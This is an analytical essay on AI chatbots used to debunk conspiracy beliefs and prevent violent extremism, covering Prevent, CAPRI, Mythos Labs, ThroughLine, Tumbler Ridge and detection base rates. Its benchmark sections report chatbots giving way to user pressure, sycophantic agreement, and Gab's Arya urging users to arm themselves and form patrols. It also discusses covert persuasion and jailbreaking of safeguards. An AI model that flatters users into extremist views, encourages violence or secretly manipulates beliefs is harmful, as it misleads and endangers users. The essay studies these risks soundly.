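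If an AI had existed in 1965 and a student had told it that the FBI was trying to destroy King, it would have found no proof in newspapers or official statements. It could have told her so, accurately, and added that the FBI was a law-enforcement agency with legal limits on its powers. Her belief would probably have weakened. Requiring the AI to say only true things would not have prevented this, because the evidence that she was right was in secret FBI files.

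In 1963, white clergymen in Alabama called King's protests extreme. He answered in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that the question was what kind of extremists people would be. In a 1966 Gallup poll, nearly two thirds of Americans viewed him unfavourably. If an elected government had let voters choose which movements to argue against, they would quite possibly have chosen his.

Most movements that governments have called extremist did not turn out to be right. COINTELPRO targeted the Ku Klux Klan, and few people regret that the Klan had trouble recruiting. But the same officials used the same powers against the civil rights movement. People would have to be willing to accept a rule for persuaders without knowing whose beliefs the next government will dislike.

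AI changes how such errors spread. Suppose 10,000 people ask about an accusation that is in fact true. If they see a thousand different counsellors, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing it, about 500 people will be misled, and the other 9,500 can contradict them. If they all ask the same model, and it has a 5 per cent chance of making that error for everyone, it will probably mislead nobody but could mislead all 10,000. The average number misled is the same, but when the model is wrong, its error looks like a consensus. This example exaggerates the difference, because real counsellors read the same newspapers and follow the same guidance, so their errors are not independent. The difference is still real, though. In the Kirk experiment, Gemini wrongly told participants in 34 separate conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

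A developer can at least correct a model everywhere with one update, which nobody can do with a thousand counsellors. But people who have already talked to the model will not learn of the correction unless someone contacts them.

### Harm and freedom of thought

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. He thought a person's own good was a sufficient reason to argue or plead with them, but never to compel them. By that standard, an AI that argues openly with a willing adult needs no justification based on harm to others, even if the belief is as harmless as thinking the moon landing was faked. Compulsory sessions do need that justification, and so does anything that penalizes refusal.

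Mill's own example, the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, is close to a conspiracy theory. He held that people should be free to publish it, but that the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where the same opinion is much closer to causing violence. If only around one in a hundred people with radical ideas ever act on them, as McCauley and Moskalenko estimate, then holding such an idea is much more like publishing the opinion than saying it to the mob.

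Mill's principle applies less clearly to hidden persuasion, which uses no force but gives people no chance to refuse. His defence of free discussion suggests an answer. He thought people are entitled to confidence in an opinion only while others are free to attack it, and nobody can argue against a persuader they do not know is there.

Human-rights law protects belief more strictly than speech. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds more than 170 states, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people express or act on their beliefs if the law provides for it and public safety or the rights of others require it. They may never restrict the freedom to hold a belief, even in a national emergency, and the article forbids coercion that would impair that freedom. A state can therefore punish a threat or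 a plot, but it cannot justify forced deradicalization by arguing that the ideology is dangerous.

Ordinary argument, such as an election leaflet, does not breach Article 18. The uncertain cases lie between argument and coercion. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested in 2021 that freedom of thought includes a right not to reveal one's thoughts, a right not to be punished for them, and protection from impermissible alteration of them. No court has settled what counts as impermissible. The right not to reveal one's thoughts is the more immediate problem for a debunking service, because the service begins by asking people to write down what they believe and how strongly. If the state runs the service, it obtains a written admission of each person's beliefs.

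### Violence as a narrower target

A service could leave people's factual beliefs alone and argue only against attacking anyone. That is easier to justify, partly because the harm principle applies more directly. The operator also has fewer chances to be wrong, because it does not have to decide who shot President Kennedy or whether an election was fair. And a government that argues against accusations about itself is acting as judge in its own case, which is not true when it argues against murder.

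The difference matters even more if a service is considering deception. *Liability to Deception and Manipulation*, a paper on undercover policing, argues that people can make themselves liable to such treatment, so that an officer who deceives them does not wrong them. Someone preparing a bombing might well be liable in this sense, but it is hard to see how someone who merely believes in chemtrails could be.

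Arguing against violence still requires political judgment, because most people approve of some wars and rebellions. Nelson Mandela helped found an armed wing of the African National Congress, and his name stayed on a US terrorism watch list until 2008. Sunstein and Vermeule accept in a footnote that some extremism is justified. A service can avoid many of these disputes by defining its target narrowly, for example as deliberate attacks on civilians, and by taking no position on the cause. It would then not try to persuade a supporter of armed resistance against an occupying army unless that person also defended such attacks.

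Moral beliefs may also deserve more protection than factual ones. An AI can show someone a photograph of the rod that held up the flag on the moon, but it has no comparable evidence that revenge is wrong. Because users cannot check values as they can check facts, they depend more on the persuader's good faith. On balance, the narrower target, support for violence, still seems easier to defend, because people of very different politics can agree to it in advance. However, there is no good evidence yet that AI can reduce support for violence, so the evidence favours targeting factual beliefs.

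### What the Prevent duty shows

Britain already asks institutions to look for dangerous beliefs. Since 2015, the Prevent duty has required schools, universities, hospitals, councils and prisons in England, Wales and Scotland to have "due regard to the need to prevent people from being drawn into terrorism". A teacher or nurse who is worried about someone can refer them. The police assess the referral, and a local panel may then offer support through the Channel programme, which the person can refuse.

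England and Wales had just under 7,000 referrals in the year to March 2024, and panels adopted about 500 of them as Channel cases. The next year they adopted roughly one in six of nearly 8,800. The largest age group in both years was 11 to 15. So most of the people staff reported, many of them children, did not receive Channel support.

A referral can have lasting effects even when it leads to no further action. In 2020 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police had unlawfully kept data about a boy whose school had referred him at the age of 11. Muslim organisations and human-rights groups have collected many accounts of students who avoid talking about religion or foreign policy because they fear a referral. These accounts come mostly from people who sought out campaigners, so they cannot show how common the fear is, and self-censorship is hard to measure. In 2019 the Court of Appeal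 found part of the government's Prevent guidance for universities on visiting speakers unlawful, because it did not help them balance the Prevent duty against their obligation to protect free speech.

Official guidance long defined extremism as vocal or active opposition to "fundamental British values", a definition that covers much lawful opinion and can easily be stretched to cover more. For example, counter-terrorism police in south-east England included the climate movement Extinction Rebellion in a guide to extremist ideologies, and withdrew the guide after the *Guardian* reported on it in January 2020.

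Defenders answer that Prevent works like child protection, in which staff report worries early and most reports lead to no further action. They say the threshold is deliberately low because a missed case can lead to deaths. They also point out that Channel is voluntary and that many referrals concern the far right or no ideology at all. Some research supports them. Joel Busher and colleagues interviewed and surveyed staff in English schools and colleges soon after the Prevent duty began. Most staff treated it as part of their ordinary duty of care, and few thought it had stifled classroom discussion, though many worried that it made Muslim students feel stigmatised. Students have more to fear from a referral than staff do, so their accounts would be better evidence of whether the duty had stifled discussion.

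Screening for ideology can miss violent people as well as harass harmless ones. Between 2019 and 2021, Prevent received three referrals about a teenager in Lancashire who was fascinated by killing. Officials closed the case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. This is one case, and closer attention might not have stopped him, but it supports looking for signs of violence rather than objectionable opinions.

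Nobody can say how many attacks Prevent has averted, for the same statistical reasons that make trials of AI difficult. The damage it does to trust is somewhat easier to see, and an AI service would damage trust in the same way if its operator had to report worrying opinions. People would learn to tell it less, as some students say they have learned to tell their teachers less.

### State, company or charity

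| Persuader | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Voters, courts and human-rights law can restrain it | It can punish, and many theories accuse it |
| Company | It already has the users and the technology | It has commercial interests and can change its instructions unannounced |
| Charity | It may have the trust of the people concerned | It depends on donors, who may include the state |

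The state has the strongest claim to decide which beliefs to change, because it is responsible for public safety and citizens can take it to court under laws that protect freedom of thought. It also has the most power to abuse that authority, since it can arrest the person it is talking to. A member of an anti-government militia would therefore be unwise to speak frankly to a government chatbot, even if its privacy notice promises confidentiality.

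A company cannot imprison anyone, and human-rights treaties do not bind it directly. It may influence more people than many governments can, though no one elected it. Its users can leave, which gives them some protection, but less if the few leading models all give the same answer. A company also has reason to avoid offending governments and large customers, and it could choose which theories to dispute on that basis without anyone outside knowing.

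A charity with former extremists on its staff probably has the best chance of a hearing, and its narrower purpose makes it easier to say when it has overstepped. But much depends on who funds it. Sunstein and Vermeule noted that outside experts help a government only while it does not seem to control them, and that the arrangement is self-defeating if a close connection is exposed. In 2016 the *Guardian* reported that a British Home Office unit had paid a communications company to produce counter-extremism campaigns that reached young Muslims through community groups and did not mention the government's role. Much of the material may have been accurate, but its recipients were wrong about who was behind it, and some community groups that had taken no money also came under suspicion.

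For most purposes, the service should probably be run by a charity that discloses its funding and publishes the exact instructions it gives the model. A board that includes people from the communities concerned could approve the list of beliefs the AI will argue against, and hear complaints that a listed belief is true or merely unpopular. The state could fund the service without choosing which beliefs to target or seeing the conversations. Correcting errors would still be awkward. If an accusation the AI had argued against turned out to be true, the charity would owe its users an apology, but it could send one only if it had kept a list of who they were and what they believed. Publishing the error and inviting former users to return would be less thorough but much safer for them, because it requires no such list.

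## Chatbots for people at risk of violent extremism

Prevention services differ in how they find the people they want to help. CAPRI, a French organisation, waits for worried families to get in touch. The company Mythos Labs works with former militants whom the authorities already know. ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, is planning a service for people whom AI companies would identify from their conversations, which is a much harder way to find them. None of the three has published a trial, so their effects are largely unknown, as were those of earlier online advertisements.

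### Advertisements before chatbots

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, launched the Redirect Method with partner organisations in the mid-2010s. When someone searched for a phrase that suggested sympathy for the Islamic State, such as one of its slogans, an advertisement appeared beside the results. The advertisement linked to existing videos that contradicted the group's promises, including footage of life in its territory and statements by defectors and clerics. Later campaigns did the same for far-right searches, and some pointed people to counselling.

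Evaluations mostly measured how many people clicked and how long they watched. These numbers show that some people who search for extremist material will look at something else, but not who those people were or whether anyone's sympathies changed. A student writing an essay on the Islamic State might well have typed the same phrase and watched the same video. Blasiak makes the same complaint about online prevention in general, where it remains unclear whether campaigns reach people at risk at all.

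One advantage of the method was that it responded to a search phrase without assessing the person, so a wrong guess only meant that someone saw an irrelevant advertisement. A service that singles out individuals and talks to them can do more good, but its mistakes are also more serious.

### A chatbot for worried families

CAPRI (the Centre for Action and Prevention against the Radicalisation of Individuals) began in 2015 as a listening service for families who feared that a relative, often a child, was becoming radicalized. Its educators and psychologists try to get the family talking again, because a young person who breaks with their family may have only the extremist group left. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes the chatbot that CAPRI later built from research, official guides and anonymized records of families' requests.

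A mother might tell the chatbot that her 16-year-old son has dropped his old friends and says that voting is a sin. The chatbot might explain which of these changes are common in teenagers, suggest how to ask him about them without starting a fight, and tell her how to reach a counsellor. It does not diagnose anyone, and it refers every case that needs professional assessment to a suitable service.

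CAPRI believes that about ten of the chatbot's roughly 50 monthly users need help. The others mostly want information, and answering them automatically may give staff more time for those who need help. About 60 per cent of the cases involve jihadist ideology, though the share involving the far right has been growing. Champion, who got these figures from CAPRI, does not report how many of those needing help went on to see a professional, or what happened to them. CAPRI anonymises the conversations, which protects families but makes these outcomes hard to trace.

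CAPRI can be useful if its advice is sound and a counsellor answers the phone. The chatbot does not have to change the mind of someone who supports violence, so its usefulness hardly depends on whether the debunking experiments would work on extremists. Its main limitation is that someone close to the person must notice a change and look for help.

### A chatbot for former militants

In a much more ambitious project, Mythos Labs deployed a chatbot called Aldous in 2025 with 52 former members of the Islamic State and two Southeast Asian jihadist groups, Jemaah Islamiyah and Jamaah Ansharut Daulah. They were taking part in rehabilitation programmes in Indonesia and the Philippines, and could talk to Aldous through WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. Aldous discussed the thoughts and feelings that had drawn them into militancy. It also produced psychological profiles and risk assessments for the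 staff.

The company told Champion that after three months 61 per cent of the participants showed lower risk and none showed higher risk. This is the only outcome figure available for an AI service that works directly with people who have belonged to violent groups, and it is very weak evidence. There was no control group, and human staff were helping the participants at the same time. The participants also knew that administrators would see everything they wrote, so they had good reason to write what administrators wanted to read. Champion does not make clear whether the company took the risk levels from Aldous's own assessments. If it did, the improvement might be little more than participants writing to please administrators.

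It is also odd that nobody got worse, because risk assessments are imprecise and, with 52 people, a few scores would normally rise by chance. Perhaps the risk categories were too broad to show small changes. Even if the result is accurate, zero out of 52 is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 7 per cent.

New offences would be a more objective measure, but they are too rare to be useful here. Champion cites a study of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States, which recorded 20 new offences, 11 of them after release and none of them terrorist. At that rate, we would expect one or two of the 52 to commit a new offence of any kind without Aldous, so finding none would be almost no evidence of the chatbot's effect.

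Eighty per cent chose to talk to Aldous although they knew about the monitoring. Refusing may have looked bad in a rehabilitation programme, but some seem to have liked talking to the chatbot. One former Islamic State fighter said he chatted with it "as if he were my friend". This kind of rapport could keep people talking on evenings when no mentor is available, but they could also become attached to a program that cannot introduce them to anyone.

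### ThroughLine and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

CAPRI's users come to it themselves and Mythos Labs gets its users from rehabilitation programmes, but ThroughLine wants to reach people whom no family member or official has noticed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine to help users who seem to be at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. When an AI system detects signs of a crisis, it passes the user to ThroughLine, which picks an available helpline nearby from a list of 1,600 in 180 countries.

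Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (April 2026) reported that ThroughLine was working on a similar service for violent extremism. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, said it would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human mental health services. ThroughLine was discussing the plan with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after a gunman attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. The Call would provide guidance while ThroughLine built the chatbot. Galen Lamphere-Englund, an adviser to the Call, also hoped to offer the tool to parents and to moderators of gaming forums.

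ThroughLine was testing the technology at the time and had set no release date. It does not seem to have launched the tool by early December 2026. The first version of the Reuters story said that extremist users of ChatGPT "will be" directed to the service. A later version, published in Free Malaysia Today as *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, says "could be", which is more accurate. OpenAI confirmed only that it works with ThroughLine, and Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply, so there is no sign that any of them has agreed to use the new tool.

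Taylor also said that ThroughLine was not using the training data of a general language model and was working with "the correct experts". A chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation almost certainly needs a general model underneath, so he may have meant that experts would supply the material for its answers, as at CAPRI. If so, the service would still have some of that model's faults.

The plan became public while OpenAI was under pressure over a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, according to Canadian police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT about eight months earlier without telling the police. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised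 Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that the company had considered alerting the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account and a human reviewer had examined it, but OpenAI had seen no "credible and imminent planning". After the police published the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since changed its criteria and would refer the original account to the police under the new ones. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community. Seven families are suing the company for negligence, according to The Verge's *Tumbler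 Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026).

Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February. Officers might have visited her, found no grounds to act and left. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any offer of help to her. OpenAI's reviewers had found her writing alarming enough to ban her but not to report her, and the company seems to have had no other response for people in that position. ThroughLine's tool could fill this gap, but it would have to recognise violence as well as ideology. The letter doesn't mention extremist beliefs, so a detector that looked only for those might have missed her.

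### One billion users

Detecting users at risk of violent extremism is very difficult because they are so rare. Suppose an AI company has one billion users, of whom 10,000 are at risk. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those 10,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which would be impressive for software that has to tell threats from jokes, novels and history homework. It would still wrongly flag about one million people, compared with 9,000 flagged correctly.

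correct flags = 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000

wrong flags = 0.001 × 999,990,000 ≈ 1,000,000

share of flagged people who are at risk = 9,000 ÷ 1,009,000 ≈ 0.9%

The detector wrongly flags about 111 people for every one it flags correctly, and it misses 1,000 people who are at risk. For even half of its flags to be correct, the company would have to reduce false flags to 9,000, or about one in every 111,000 users.

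ThroughLine's experience with suicide may be a poor guide here, because suicidal thoughts are much more common. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, or some 1.2 million people, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The same imaginary detector would do far better with them:

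| Per billion users | Suicidal planning | Violent extremism |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,500,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,350,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong flags | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 0.9% |

The 10,000 is invented, but the true number would have to be more than a hundred times higher before the two problems became comparable.

A company can improve on this by having people check the flags. If each check took five minutes, a million flags would keep about 50 reviewers busy for a year, which a large company could afford. If the reviewers recognised 90 per cent of the people at risk and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the others, they would identify 8,100 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the harmless conversations that software flags by mistake are the ones that look most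 like threats. A reviewer who reads a detailed account of a shooting cannot always tell whether the writer is planning it or writing a thriller. Strangers would also have read the private conversations of a million people.

Even a correct flag does not mean that the person is planning an attack. If one in a hundred people at risk would ever carry one out, about 90 of the million flags would be for future attackers.

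The errors would affect some groups more than others. Detectors work worse on memes, images and video than on text, as Blasiak notes, so they could miss people who mostly share pictures. The OSCE warns that bias or gaps in a prevention chatbot's training data could lead it to wrongly label a disproportionate number of people from a minority group as at risk. In a country with a very broad legal definition of extremism, that label could get them into serious trouble.

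### From a flag to a counsellor

The harm from these errors depends on what the company does next. Showing a million people a helpline address would be a minor nuisance, but reporting them to the police would be intolerable. An offer of help falls between the two, and how people receive it depends heavily on its wording.

A message telling people that software had marked them as possible extremists would be wrong 111 times out of 112. It would insult most recipients and confirm to the rest that they were being watched. In Blasiak's workshops, practitioners warned that one misinterpretation or badly timed message could permanently put a person off seeking help. Showing the same offer to everyone who asks about an extremist group, for themselves or for someone they are worried about, would probably be safer. As with the Redirect Method, the operator would then be responding to a topic and would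 not have to accuse anyone.

Many people will ignore the offer. If one in eight accepted, as in Foote and colleagues' Reddit study, about 1,100 of the 9,000 people at risk would start a conversation, along with 125,000 of those flagged by mistake. People flagged by mistake might accept less often, having less reason to, but they would still greatly outnumber the people the service was built for. The counsellors behind the chatbot couldn't talk to everyone who accepted, so the chatbot would have to sort people again, with the same kinds of error.

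A chatbot may mistake a joke for a threat, or miss a coded phrase that any member of an extremist movement would recognise. Such mistakes are more likely in languages with little training text. Prevention workers often rely on former extremists and survivors, whom clients find credible, and the OSCE doubts that a chatbot openly labelled as AI would seem as authentic. Having the chatbot pose as a former extremist to gain credibility would mean lying to clients. The OSCE also warns that users can trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards, and asks who would be legally responsible if a prevention chatbot then produced something illegal.

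A referral fails if there is nobody suitable to receive it. Many countries have suicide lines, but far fewer have services for people drawn to extremism, and a volunteer trained to help suicidal callers may not know what to tell a man who wants revenge on a minority. Many people at risk are not mentally ill, so a mental health service may be the wrong place to send them. People can also drop out before they reach a service, because someone willing to type to a chatbot at two in the morning may not want to phone a stranger the next day. Fewer would probably drop out if a counsellor could join the same chat with the person's permission.

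Follow-up is the only way to learn whether these services worked, and Henry Fraser, an AI researcher, told Reuters that ThroughLine's success might depend on it. But follow-up conflicts with anonymity. CAPRI lets users speak freely but cannot easily find out what happened to them. Mythos Labs can follow its participants for months, but they know that officials can read what they write. A service could let users choose a random code and give it to the counsellor they eventually see. The counsellor could then report that someone had used the code, without naming them, so that the service could measure whether its referrals succeed.

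### When to call the police

AI companies already report some users to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its procedure. Software flags conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss the case or ban the user, who may appeal. If there are signs of serious harm, others investigate further, and the company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. It can do so even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a date. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

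OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give the number of arrests, the countries involved or a figure for any earlier period. Without such details, it is unclear how many of the referrals averted crimes and how many frightened innocent people. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, but has not said that it will include how often referrals were mistaken.

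Two known cases, neither involving extremism, show the strengths and weaknesses of reporting users to law enforcement. Both involved threats against people close to the user. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police found that he had also been bombarding her with harassing messages, many of which she had kept. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *USA Today*. The police could check the conversations against what he had done, and OpenAI's report may have saved her life.

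The Brazilian case is less clear. Police accused a farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag, and he denies guilt. His lawyer objects that investigators received only his side of the conversation. In the Florida case, too, the file reportedly contained none of ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether the user was answering questions in a story or the chatbot was encouraging him, so both investigators and defendants should have them.

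Fear of being reported could also keep people who need help from speaking openly. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, compares this with an old dilemma in psychotherapy. In 1969 a student in California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he intended to. The state's supreme court later held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Therapists objected that patients would stop confiding in them. An AI company faces the same dilemma with less information. A therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, but the company's reviewer may have only text. American law allows companies to disclose conversations in an emergency but leaves them to set their own standards.

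After Tumbler Ridge, companies have a strong incentive to report too much. Seven families are suing OpenAI over a referral it did not make, while someone who gets an unnecessary police visit may never learn what prompted it. Publishing the number of mistaken referrals would give companies some incentive to avoid them.

A prevention service would need stricter limits on reporting users than a general platform might adopt, because it invites people to discuss thoughts that might get them reported. It could report only serious threats against people or places, and tell users this before the conversation starts. It would keep hatred, approval of past attacks and membership of a legal group private. ThroughLine had not decided whether to alert the authorities at all, though Taylor said it would consider the risk of making someone's behaviour worse when deciding.

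No service can promise complete secrecy, since governments can demand records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the content of users' conversations and other data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. A service that deletes its transcripts quickly has less to hand over. But ThroughLine's users would arrive because an AI company had flagged them, so even if ThroughLine kept everything confidential, the AI company would still have the original conversation.

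### When ending a conversation ends the last contact

Banning a user is simpler than helping them, and sometimes it is right. A user who keeps asking how to get a gun into a school should not receive answers, and a chatbot that keeps chatting pleasantly about the plan might make it feel normal. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence. If this happened several times, it might temporarily suspend the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI was also working on a way to notify parents when it suspended a teenager's account for this reason.

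Taylor objects that people tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell anyone else. If the chatbot shuts down the conversation, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still have no support. People can also go elsewhere. A 2025 New York University study cited by Reuters found that sympathisers of militant groups moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms tightened their moderation under police pressure. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account. A banned user can also run an open-weight model at home, where no one will see the conversation or offer a helpline.

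This does not show that bans cause violence. The people who move to Telegram may be the most committed, who would have ignored an offer of help anyway, and a ban also makes planning a little less convenient. But an operator can withhold dangerous help without ending contact. The chatbot could refuse to discuss weapons and targets, explain why, and keep offering to talk about what has happened or to bring in a counsellor. If the operator does ban someone, the notice could link to an independent service that works without an account. This would cost almost nothing and would give people in the position of the Tumbler Ridge attacker at least one other place to seek help.

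No one has published data on whether people seek help after a chatbot ends a conversation, or whether they do so more often when it keeps talking. A company could find out by randomly varying the message users see when the chatbot ends a conversation, and counting how many follow the help link.

### What practitioners advise

The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They opposed covert or pushy use, which people could experience as manipulation or surveillance. Some worried that chatbots built in richer countries would impose foreign values elsewhere. They also pointed out that their field has no common standard for when to step in or refer a case to someone else. A developer who programs such a threshold into a chatbot therefore has to invent it, and the same untested rule will apply to every user.

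The OSCE is more cautious still. It places prevention chatbots among the higher-risk uses it considers, and advises organisations not to use generative AI in this work until they can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The projects it knew of had not shared the evaluation data needed to judge them meaningfully. It recommends small pilots, consultation with the people affected, and standard tests of whether a model can tell non-violent extremism from incitement to terrorism. It also warns governments and donors not to treat chatbots as a cheap substitute for existing services. That risk seems real, since a chatbot's thousands of conversations look more productive in an annual report than a mentor's dozen clients.

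Blasiak would restrict chatbots to low-risk contexts at an early stage of radicalization. This makes sense because a clumsy reply does less damage to someone who is merely curious than to someone who is close to violence. But people at an early stage are harder to detect because they have given few signs. Convicted militants are already known, but they have strong reasons to hide what they think, and a mistake with them could be much more dangerous.

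Services that people contact on their own avoid most of this difficulty. They do not need to scan a billion users' conversations, and a family that asks for advice has already agreed to receive it. CAPRI's chatbot therefore fits the practitioners' advice better than ThroughLine's plan, although at ten serious cases a month it reaches very few people. The most sensible way to expand such services would be to advertise them widely, in more languages, and to hire enough counsellors to answer the people who respond.

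## Whether general AI assistants should take on the role

Few people will open a chatbot built for violence prevention. Someone with a violent or conspiratorial idea is much more likely to mention it to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or a companion app, so the developer has to decide how the model should respond. The model could refuse to discuss the subject, answer questions about it accurately, openly disagree with the user, provide an openly declared debunking service for an operator, or secretly try to change the user's mind.

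### How assistants respond now

The Christchurch Call Foundation has tested 11 chatbots with a benchmark called Elevate. Most earlier safety work on terrorism focused on practical help with tasks such as planning an attack or producing propaganda. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, said her team wanted to study an earlier stage, when a person's motivation to cause harm is still developing (Jankowicz, 2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*).

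Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe how what appears to be the same benchmark worked before it had a name. Researchers write opening messages like those a vulnerable person might send, and a panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then holds a conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the whole exchange. In some scenarios the user wants information, and the chatbot must recognize when to withhold part of the answer. In others the user has a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid making it more extreme. At a minimum, it must not endorse extreme ideas or introduce new ones.

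A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges decide that it did. The foundation uses a majority vote because both the judges and the people it had consulted disagreed about what counts as harm when nobody is yet planning an attack. This is reasonable, but a chatbot may fail a scenario even when a large minority of judges thought the user was only venting.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) reports tests of ten chatbots by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. Human analysts played the user, and the British government's AI Security Institute funded the tests. Six of the chatbots were general-purpose assistants, and three were companions, which simulate a friend or partner. The tenth was Arya, from Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

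The analysts posed as people interested in antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. Some were only curious, some were already convinced, and some were considering taking action. Each chatbot had 18 conversations of ten messages. The first two messages were the same for every chatbot. After that, the analysts adapted to its replies but used no technical tricks to defeat its safeguards. Two analysts scored each reply from 1 (clearly discourages harm) to 5 (endorses or assists harm).

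| Chatbot | Average risk (1 to 5) | Replies scored 4 or 5, out of 180 | Most common kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 0 | Challenge with detailed guidance (75%) |
| Grok 4 | 1.3 | 2 | Challenge with detailed guidance (76%) |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 0 | Challenge with detailed guidance (72%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | 2 | Challenge with detailed guidance (62%) |
| Character.ai (companion) | 1.6 | 5 | Brief challenge (45%) |
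| Llama, through Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 | Change of subject (22%) |
| Gemini 3 | 1.9 | 14 | Challenge with detailed guidance (51%) |
| Nomi (companion) | 2.2 | 22 | Uncritical agreement (49%) |
| Replika (companion) | 2.2 | 6 | Uncritical agreement (43%) |
| Arya | 4.2 | 162 | Active encouragement (76%) |

*Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) reports that Arya told a user who feared crime by migrants to "Arm your household now" and suggested a patrol of trusted white men. Dukić and colleagues counted 26 instances of Arya encouraging people to prepare for war or form vigilante groups, so their statement that none of the models encouraged violence is true only in a narrow sense. Among the other nine chatbots, about one reply in 30 scored 4 or 5. Most of the high-risk replies across all ten reinforced a belief or a grievance, and over half of them supported a conspiracy theory.

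Claude did best. It identified where a conversation was heading, suggested constructive ways to address the grievance, and encouraged the user to talk to people they trusted. But even if none of 18 conversations goes badly wrong, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 18 per cent. Several companies have since replaced the models that ISD tested.

The comparison with companions is not quite fair either, because the analysts set up the companions as "edgy" and "judgement-free" friends, and those instructions may explain some of the extra risk. A more general weakness is that every conversation involved someone drifting towards extremism, and none involved a history student, novelist or worried parent. A chatbot that treated every user as a suspected terrorist could therefore have earned a perfect score.

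### Giving way under pressure

Leaving out Arya, the average risk score rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, while Claude's did not change. In a conversation about the supposed harm feminism does to men, Nomi disagreed at first but ended with "I will no longer defend feminism". Some of the rise may be due to the analysts, who were told to press harder when a chatbot began to accept a harmful idea. But real users might do the same, and they could continue past ten messages.

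Dukić and colleagues suggest that a model's early caution has less influence as the conversation gets longer, and that companies train models to please users. They cite an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the model agreed with users ten times as often as it criticised them. That ratio alone proves little, because most of what people say to ChatGPT gives it no reason to disagree. But OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o because it was too agreeable.

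The problem extends to settled science. Research backed by UNESCO and University College London found that 15 AI models gave accurate answers about climate change but abandoned them when users objected, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). Accuracy in analysing climate policy fell to 33.8 per cent. The "eventually" in the title could mean two rounds of objections or twenty, and a model that holds out for twenty is much safer. Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 frontier models on 904 realistic scenarios, many with pressure that built up over several messages. The scenarios covered six categories of behaviour, including honesty and avoiding manipulation, and even the best models had gaps in some of them.

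In the debunking experiments, the system prompt instructed the model to argue, and most conversations ended after three rounds. An ordinary assistant without that instruction may correct a user's extremist claims at first and agree with them an hour later. The user would then believe that he had won a fair argument, which is worse than if the assistant had never disagreed.

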